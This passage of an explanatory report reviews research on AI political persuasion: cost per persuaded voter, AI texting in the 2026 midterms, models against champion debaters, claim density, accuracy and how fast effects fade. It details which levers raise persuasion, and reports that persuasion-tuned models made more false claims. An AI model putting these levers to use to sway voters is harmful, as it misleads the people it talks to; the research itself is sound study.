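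Chen and colleagues defend the 1% by arguing that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Other evidence points to small effects, at least in prominent races. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes* describes a study by Allcott and colleagues in which removing political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman's best guess, from field experiments with many kinds of contact, was that campaigns persuade one in 800 of the voters they contact before a general election. At that rate, a 5-cent advert would cost $40 per person persuaded, still slightly less than the cheapest chatbot.

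The chatbot's effect probably needs a discount too, though a smaller one, because people can look away from a video while it plays, but someone typing replies must be paying some attention. If the same 14% applied to the chatbot, it would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded person. The real cost is presumably between that and the undiscounted $48 to $74, but nobody has run the field experiment that would settle it. Chatbots might therefore be cheaper than adverts if adverts hardly work, but these figures don't show that they are.

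### Running out of people

A campaign willing to pay $74 per vote would soon run out of people to talk to on Prolific, which has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would win over about 5,500 people.

Meta has a far larger audience, but most people who see the advert ignore it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 73 (about 0.9%) replied to the chatbot at least twice. Chen and colleagues calculated that if half of all American adults, 130 million people, saw the advert, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and 57,000 would stay persuaded. They suggest this may be an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations. At the lower response rate of the advert without payment, the same 130 million people would yield about 490,000 conversations, many only one message long, and about 25,000 persuaded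 people.

The larger campaign would cost about $4.2 million, or 3% of what James Talarico had spent on the Texas Senate race by late October 2026. A campaign that tried to persuade more people this way would run out of people willing to talk long before it ran out of money.

The researchers conclude that video is much easier to scale, but this also depends on the discount. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. At the 1% assumption, it would persuade 21,000 of them, or one in 2,000, which is only slightly better than the one in 2,300 that the chatbot would persuade among those who saw its advert. At the experts' median, the video campaign would persuade 294,000 people, or about one in 143, which would give it a much larger advantage.

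A campaign could also offer people more money to talk. The share of people who typed at least one message was about three times as high with the $1 offer, although the adverts with and without it ran at different times and differed in other ways. If a $10 payment attracted 10 million voters, the payments would cost $100 million. At the 5% rate, the campaign would win over 500,000 people for $200 each, plus the cost of the adverts. A national campaign could raise that much. We don't know whether 10 million people would accept, and those who did might take the money without thinking much about the argument.

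### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

The midterm campaigns tried a cheaper way to start conversations. They texted voters directly, and an AI took over when someone replied. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, gave CBS News figures that work out to one conversation for every 86 texts, or 1.2%. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth exchange with the AI. These rates are not far from the 0.9% on Meta, although the channel, subject and year all differed.

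It took 86 texts to get one conversation, so each cent a text costs adds 86 cents to the price of a conversation. Texting is therefore cheaper per conversation than the unpaid Meta advert only if a text costs less than about 4 cents. If all of Vector's 35,000 conversations had been as effective as those in the first experiment, they would have persuaded about 1,750 people across all the campaigns the firm worked for.

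Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), he put the initial response rate at 5% to 10% and said that 10% to 20% of those people exchange ten or more texts. All these numbers come from a firm that sells the service, and an hour-long text exchange may include long pauses.

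Campaigns also use these conversations to learn where voters stand. Convos, another supplier, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi personally phoned voters whom the AI had rated as strongly opposed. For a campaign with few volunteers, this information could justify the cost even if the AI changed no minds.

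Phone calls did much worse. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* describes how Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI calling service in 2024. It made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes without taking up human callers' time, but nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer.

### How campaigns wear out their welcome

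Cheap outreach may also make it harder to get people's attention. Jessica Alter, who co-founded the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, told KERA News that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One Ohio voter described getting up to five messages a day. Each campaign has little reason to hold back, because it gets all the benefit of its own texts, while the annoyance they cause also hurts other campaigns. If AI makes each reply more valuable, campaigns will probably send more texts, and the share of people who answer may fall.

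*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) suggests that hearing from a chatbot puts people off future campaign contact more than hearing from a person does. The researchers asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted, by either a person or a chatbot, on behalf of a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Whether it was a person or a chatbot made no detectable difference to how willing people said they were to take part. But those who imagined the chatbot were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.50 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind the campaign, by about half a point.

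People's answers about an imagined encounter are weak evidence of what they would do. Average willingness to take part was about 3.7 out of 7, but only one or two campaign texts in 100 lead to a conversation with the AI. The finding about avoidance is still worrying for campaigns, because more of them will have to disclose that they use AI. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant.

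### Why exposure varies more than persuasiveness

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that pieces of content differ more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Suppose someone publishes 100 posts. The weakest persuades 0.5% of the people who see it and the strongest 2%, a fourfold difference. Ninety-nine of the posts reach 1,000 people each and one reaches 200,000, a 200-fold difference. The strongest post would persuade 20 people with the smaller audience, while the weakest would persuade 1,000 with the larger one, so someone who could have only one advantage would do better with the larger audience.

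The Meta trial also shows that there is more to gain from getting people to talk than from persuading them better. Of the people who saw the advert offering $1, 0.9% had a conversation, and 5% of those stayed persuaded. A persuader that never failed would multiply the number who stayed persuaded by at most 20, while getting everyone who saw the advert to talk would multiply it by about 113. Hackenburg and colleagues, who include Tappin, accept that this limits what their own results imply, noting that few people outside a paid study would give a persuader 14 minutes.

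Reach matters less when the audience is small and fixed, such as the members of a legislature or the undecided voters in one district. Once a campaign has reached them all, only better persuasion can help. Wider reach also adds nothing when a message has no effect, and a message that puts people off does more harm the further it spreads. In a general election, where average effects are close to zero, having a message that works slightly rather than not at all may matter more than another million views.

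Creators also can't get high exposure at will, even though exposure varies widely. Most content reaches few people, and its creators can't choose to make the one post in 100 that spreads. They can buy views, but then the price of views matters more than how widely exposure varies. Increasing persuasiveness can also reduce exposure. Conversational AI may persuade people more but reach fewer of them, because a conversation takes more effort than watching a video.

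Fake accounts can get exposure without paying for adverts. If an account costs $1 to set up and run, and its posts get 1,000 views before the platform removes it, each view costs a tenth of a cent, a fiftieth of the practitioners' price for a YouTube advert. If the posts get only 10 views, each one costs 10 cents, twice as much as the advert. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't judge how expensive exposure is from the price of an account without knowing the size of its audience. Glancing at a post is also a much weaker exposure than having to sit through an advert.

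Very small effects can matter if exposure continues for years. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single political advert is a tiny part of the political communication a person meets in a lifetime, so persuasion could produce almost all of a person's political attitudes even if experiments on single adverts detected little effect. But showing voters an average of 754 adverts over eight months had minimal results, which shows that the effects don't simply grow in proportion to the number of adverts. The argument applies best to whoever supplies a large share of what a person reads and hears, which no ordinary campaign does.

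### What would loosen the limit

Messaging apps are the most obvious way for outsiders to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns in India and Brazil already use WhatsApp heavily, and that American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle. A message to someone's phone doesn't have to compete for a place in a feed, but it does have to pass the platform's checks on who is sending it, which Hackenburg and colleagues expect to become stricter as AI improves. Messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but a campaign's AI starts out messaging people who don't know it.

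A companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, would spread the cost of recruitment over many conversations. If recruiting someone costs $3.63 and that person has 100 conversations, recruitment costs less than 4 cents per conversation. Adding 5 cents for computing brings the total to about 9 cents, compared with $3.68 for a single conversation. The cost per persuaded person would not fall nearly as much, because the hundredth conversation on the same subject is unlikely to persuade as many people as the first. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and become attached to them. But anyone who wanted this advantage would first have to build a product that people liked enough to keep using, in competition with companies that already have one.

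Nobody has to recruit people to talk to an assistant they already use. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center, which is about as many as the 130 million people in the Meta calculation. If each of them had one conversation as persuasive as those in the first experiment, 6.5 million people would stay persuaded, rather than 57,000. This is an upper limit, because many of them never ask about politics and the 5% figure comes from a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade. An outsider couldn't get close to that number without the cooperation of the company that runs the assistant or a way to influence what the assistant reads.

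ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, has so far mostly declined to advise people on how to vote. For CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), Princeton researchers had ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask it election questions from their own accounts. Users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked which candidate to choose. Before the midterms, ChatGPT picked a better match in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the vote, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it picked one in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards, none did. The change of tense may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI seems to have taken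 special care before the election and less afterwards.

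## How persuasive language models are in conversation

In experiments with more than 100,000 people, language models that were trying to persuade typically moved people's views by about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Recent models are more persuasive than champion debaters. Researchers are less sure why the models are persuasive, and the experiments took place in conditions that favour persuasion.

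### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest of these projects, with three experiments covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasive strategies. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges over nine minutes. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 scale points.

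The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions separately, which let them estimate how much each contributed.

| Change | Effect without it (scale points) | Added effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| A judge that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
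| Ten times as much computing in the original training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| A judge that picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The judge, which scores candidate replies for persuasiveness, raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, according to an early version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much. The judge was also limited to the strategy the software had assigned, so one that could switch strategies might do better.

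Bigger models persuaded more people when their later training was the same, but differences in that training seem to matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That exceeds the 3.2-point gain projected from a hundredfold increase in computing. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. So having the most computing power doesn't guarantee a company or state the most persuasive model.

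Studies disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that conversation was clearly more persuasive with both models they tested. But their 200-word message still had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversation (6.9 points against 10.5), and most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A campaign that struggles to hold people's attention for a nine-minute conversation might do better with the message.

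### Tailoring arguments to the listener

Personalisation added less than half a point in these experiments, although many people fear it more than any other technique. Other researchers have reported larger gains. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to, but that other large studies found little benefit from such targeting. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better than untailored ones. In a series of political experiments described in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), personalisation proved ineffective when compared with a group that didn't receive it, although it had looked like the most effective strategy before the researchers added that group.

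Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.43-point effect. With 150 people in each group, they could reliably detect only effects of about 6.5 points or more. A small study will usually miss a 0.43-point effect, and if it does detect one, it will probably overestimate its size.

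Personalisation can help only if different arguments work on different people. The small gain from personalisation suggests that an argument that works on one person mostly works on others too. This is evidence against the idea that each person has their own hidden weakness that an algorithm could find, but it doesn't rule it out, because the models knew only a few basic facts about each person and had no record of years of behaviour.

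### Candidates and campaign adverts

Most of this research concerns policies, which people often hold loose views on. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* describes experiments on choices between candidates, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in late 2024, then talked to a model that argued for one of them. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points out of 100, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3.

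The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles shortly before their countries' 2025 elections. The effects were about three times as large as among Americans, at up to 10 points. One plausible reason is that Americans had already heard almost everything about Trump and Harris, which would fit Kalla and Broockman's account of why general election campaigns have so little effect.

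A shift in a candidate's rating may not change a vote. In the *Peer Review File* published with the *Nature* article, a referee who had read an earlier draft about American voters asked how many people had crossed the midpoint, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 hasn't switched sides. David Rand, a senior author, later said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland had switched when asked how they would vote that day. That is a large share for a single conversation, but they were surveyed right after it and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

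Lin and colleagues estimated that their American effects were about four times as large as those of political adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The advert figures came from earlier studies with different participants. The March 2026 comparison of seven models by Chen and colleagues, which involved 19,145 people, tested models and an advert in the same experiment. On in-state tuition for immigrants without legal status, a conversation raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short campaign video by 13.5. (These are shares of people, not scale points.)

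For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their 2025 experiment instead. Reweighting that result to match the new participants lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The models scored 13.6 points.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in their 2025 experiments. Comparing those results with their newer ones, they conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. But the two projects had different participants, and newer models differ from older ones in their later training as well as their general ability, so the cause is uncertain.

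Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. On tuition, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 22.4 and Grok 4 scored 18.8. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 16.7% of minds on the minimum wage, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5, 13.6% for Gemini 3 and 10.7% for Grok 4. These percentages are net of the control group.

### AI against skilled persuaders

A person who can reply to the listener is harder for a model to out-perform than an advert. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against skilled persuaders competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The models and the human persuaders argued about the same ten British policies, and the researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI.

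The researchers found their best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed how much each of their conversations had shifted the listener's view and what the AI would have said instead. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

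| Persuader | Effect over control (scale points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Each human figure has a margin of error of 1.4 to 2.1 points. The AI figure is the average of the first two studies. Pooling all three studies of attitudes gives an AI figure of about 12.9 points, which is still 4.6 points ahead of the debaters before they were coached and 5.9 ahead of the canvassers.

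The researchers also estimated each person's effect, in case a few people were far more persuasive than the average. The best scored 9.9, four points below the AI. These estimates are cautious because each person had few conversations and the method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would have been by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

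AI's lead was largest, at 8.7 points, among listeners who began fairly opposed to the policy. It was 3.7 points among those who began fairly supportive, though they also had less room to become more supportive.

An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), instead found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would be a lead of half a point for AI, and the top of the interval would be a lead of about 2 points.

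However, most of the review's estimates don't compare AI with people in live conversation. Seven of the 12 come from single written messages, where writing quickly is no advantage because the human author can take as long as necessary. Two others come from the earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the human persuader was a campaign video. The review's search also ended in May 2025, so it covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model, the topic and the format together, AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 estimates are too few for such an analysis, but the pattern fits the later results, in which AI was more persuasive than people in live typed conversation.

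### AI at human speed

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and began replying in less than a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed some of the models' replies by about 92 seconds and adjusted those models' instructions every day to bring their average length close to the debaters'.

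The slower AI lost 4.2 points, which erased its lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners stayed for almost exactly as many exchanges as before, so they hadn't become bored and left. But their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. They also thought the slower AI seemed more human.

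When held to human speed and message length, current models are about as persuasive as coached champion debaters, so their advantage comes from how much they can write. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, we can't tell which mattered more. Human persuaders might also catch up where they can paste in prepared answers. The experiment disabled copying and pasting, but a real campaign could give its volunteers a library of such answers.

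People also speak much faster than the debaters typed, at around 150 words a minute rather than 34 (54 words in 95 seconds). AI's lead might therefore shrink in spoken conversation, where people can also rely on rapport. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) shows that AI can shift opinions by voice too, by about 0.4 to 1 point on an 11-point scale, depending on which side it argued. This result doesn't show whether a skilled human speaker would do better.

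### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's lead comes from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, in a conversation. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

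The earlier *Levers* experiments had similar results. Arguing with facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy and produced the most claims, while some strategies from persuasion psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 5.6 claims. At 0.30 points each, the extra 16.9 claims would account for about 5.1 points of the 6.5-point difference.

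These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. A model told to use facts also changes its tone, length and structure. Lin and colleagues came closer to a direct test by forbidding some of their models to use facts. The effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. But as Chen and colleagues point out, such a ban may make a model worse in other ways, and testing a model without facts can't show whether 37 claims persuade better than 12.

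The debaters' results also fit the theory poorly. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.5. The slowed AI made 12 claims, so it should have been more persuasive than the debaters if only the number of claims mattered, but it wasn't. Either the debaters were also persuasive for some other reason, or extra claims help only in large numbers.

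*Just the Facts* (2026) used AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The AI lost much of its effect when it could use neither evidence nor reasoned counterarguments. Asking it to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims by about a third, to 17.7 per conversation, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. But the test was probably too weak to detect the loss expected from making fewer claims. If each claim adds 0.30 points, nine fewer would reduce the effect by 2.7 points, which is less than the experiment's margins of error of about 4 points for similar comparisons.

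Chen and colleagues challenge the *Levers* results most directly. They gave their models the instruction that had worked best in those experiments, which was to use information, and found no overall benefit. In November 2025, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 percentage points to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but lowered Gemini 3's from 15.9 to 13.6 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The estimates for individual models are imprecise, but an earlier GPT model had also been less persuasive with the instruction.

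To find out why, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no association with changes of opinion. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this far more often without the instruction about information. But the suggestions may be a result of people changing their minds rather than the cause, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone it has already persuaded.

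Newer models may have less to gain from an instruction to supply facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer model the same instructions for persuasion as the *Levers* experiments and counted 2.01 claims per message, 2.9 times the rate in *Levers*. A model that already supplies plenty of facts might respond to a request for more by reciting statistics and neglecting everything else. Nobody has tested this explanation.

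It is also unclear why a large number of claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little evidence. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two explanations would be fairly close to rational persuasion, if the claims were true. The third would be closer to manipulation, because a long list of weak arguments would work as well as a good case.

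### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the *Levers* experiments, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals judged 81% of 466,769 claims by the models to be more accurate than not. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. If it also went from making 10 claims to making 25, the number of accurate claims would roughly double, from 7.8 to 15.5 on average, while the number of inaccurate ones would more than quadruple, from 2.2 to 9.5.

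The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to supply 25 claims may run out of accurate ones, though the experiments didn't test this.

More persuasive models aren't necessarily less accurate. Using the judge to pick persuasive replies reduced open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

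In the 2026 experiments, how strongly listeners felt they were being lied to was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were equally associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with changes of opinion. A campaign therefore doesn't need to lie to persuade people, but checking its facts wouldn't make it more persuasive either.

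In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, despite instructions to be truthful. Co-author Gabriela Czarnek suggests the models reproduce inequalities in the information available to them. A campaign using such a model could mislead voters without intending to, and few voters would notice.

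### How far these results extend

All these experiments used volunteers, most of them paid, who gave the persuader several minutes of attention. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier research mainly used Western participants and public policy questions. Weighting the *Levers* results to match the British population on age, sex and education hardly changed them, but weighting can't add people who would never agree to such a conversation.

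The listeners also heard only one side. Rival campaigns would try to persuade the same voters, so much of the effect could cancel out. If the effects simply subtracted, a campaign using AI would gain 13.9 − 8.3 = 5.6 points against one using elite debaters, and nothing against one using an equally good model. In reality, the order of the conversations and the strength of each case would also matter, but no listener in these experiments heard two persuaders argue about the same question. The experiments also matched people with strangers, while much real persuasion happens between people who know each other.

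Even under these favourable conditions, the results fall well short of mind control. The most persuasive combination in the *Levers* experiments produced a shift of about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Someone who began at 20 and moved by that amount would end at 46, still slightly opposed. People with firm views may be harder to move. In the budget experiment by Wise and colleagues, moderate participants who were open to others' arguments seemed more easily convinced, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This finding is exploratory and comes from a small study, but a method for controlling any chosen person would have to work on people with extreme views too.

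Larger models alone seem unlikely to close the gap if a hundredfold increase in computing adds roughly the projected 3.2 points. Better training could add more, and no one knows the limit. But these experiments give no sign of a technique that works on everyone. The models did somewhat better than the best humans with most audiences, largely by making more claims than a person could type.

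## Whether the change lasts and reaches behaviour

Researchers measured most of these effects using ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation. Voters often act weeks later, and many people hold opinions they never act on. The few researchers who went back to their participants found that most of the effect on political opinions disappears within months. AI can get people to sign petitions and give money, but the conversations that change the most opinions don't necessarily produce the most action.

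### How fast political effects fade

The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who in September 2026 re-surveyed 2,782 participants from their experiments with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten). AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (95% interval −1.1 to 1.9), so it may have vanished.

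About 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but this doesn't show that AI's effects last longer, because the interval for the humans extends to 26%. AI's effects might have been expected to fade faster, since its long, fast messages leave listeners less time to criticise them, and opinions that people form with little thought tend to fade sooner. The researchers saw no sign of this. They also point out that an effect still present after months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The follow-up is somewhat weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because the researchers registered only the experiments in advance.

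Other researchers followed up sooner and found more of the effect left. In the American experiment on Harris and Trump by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. Slightly more remained after a month in the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found no detectable fading after two months.

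| Conversations | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, AI on candidates | 1 month | about 33% |
| *Levers*, AI on British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, AI on college tuition | 5 weeks | 38–57%, depending on the measure |
| Costello and colleagues, AI on conspiracy theories | 2 months | about 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI on British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |
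| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), humans on British policies | 5–10 months | 5% |

The political results don't fit a constant rate of decay. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 1% would be left after five months, yet 14% remained after five to ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades early and the rest fades slowly. The effect of newspaper opinion pieces seems to fade in the same way. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which this effect roughly halved over ten days and then held steady for up to a month.

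This pattern fits Zaller's account of opinion. Most new arguments fade within weeks, leaving the few that people remember or have made part of their own view.

### Why conspiracy beliefs stayed changed

The conspiracy study's design might explain its result, but the time that had passed can't, because two months is longer than one. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something else. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than it did in the control group. The effect would still have been 12.7 points if everyone who skipped the follow-ups had returned to their original level of belief.

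Costello and colleagues think that ordinary debunking often fails because believers in the same conspiracy theory rely on different evidence. Rebutting someone's own reasons may have a lasting effect because it leaves them with few other grounds for the belief. Arguments for a policy usually don't rebut the case against it, which politicians and newspapers keep repeating. Baum and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be short-lived on issues where people keep encountering conflicting information. However, the conspiracy study had no untailored dialogue for comparison, so it can't show that tailoring made the effect last.

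Conspiracy theories concern facts rather than values, but that alone doesn't make a change in belief about them last. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), which reports two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants, found that the gains from fact-checks are often temporary.

A newer study of AI dialogues had mixed results over time. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes chatbot conversations held soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had talked to the chatbot about the first attempt had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from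 the public. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

The original study has also needed correcting. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules for participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They told *Science*, which published the study, that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. In September 2026 they released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still reported a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the sceptical *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, says that he and his students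 reproduced the study's results in two independent experiments. The figures of 16.8 and 12.7 points come from the uncorrected analysis, so they may change a little, but the finding looks sound.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether changing opinions also changes what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

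The researchers then compared different versions of the AI. If experiments on opinion were a good guide to behaviour, the versions that did most to increase support for a petition should also have collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, these figures are imprecise. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The experiments give no evidence of a link, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

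The evidence on using facts about the issue is firmer, because the researchers randomly assigned the instruction to use them. In the first experiment, this instruction nearly tripled the effect on support for the petition but made little difference to signing. In the second, it raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies, while an AI that could combine all of them raised it by 23.7. AI's ability to supply large numbers of claims, which seems to explain much of its lead over human debaters, may therefore be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions.

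Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The pattern for opinions also appears in candidate ratings. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots had little effect on people who already preferred the candidate being promoted. The rise in signatures is therefore weak evidence that AI can make people act against their convictions, because most of the people it led to sign already agreed with the cause and only had to be asked well.

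A charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's advantage over professionals extends to behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated subject. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

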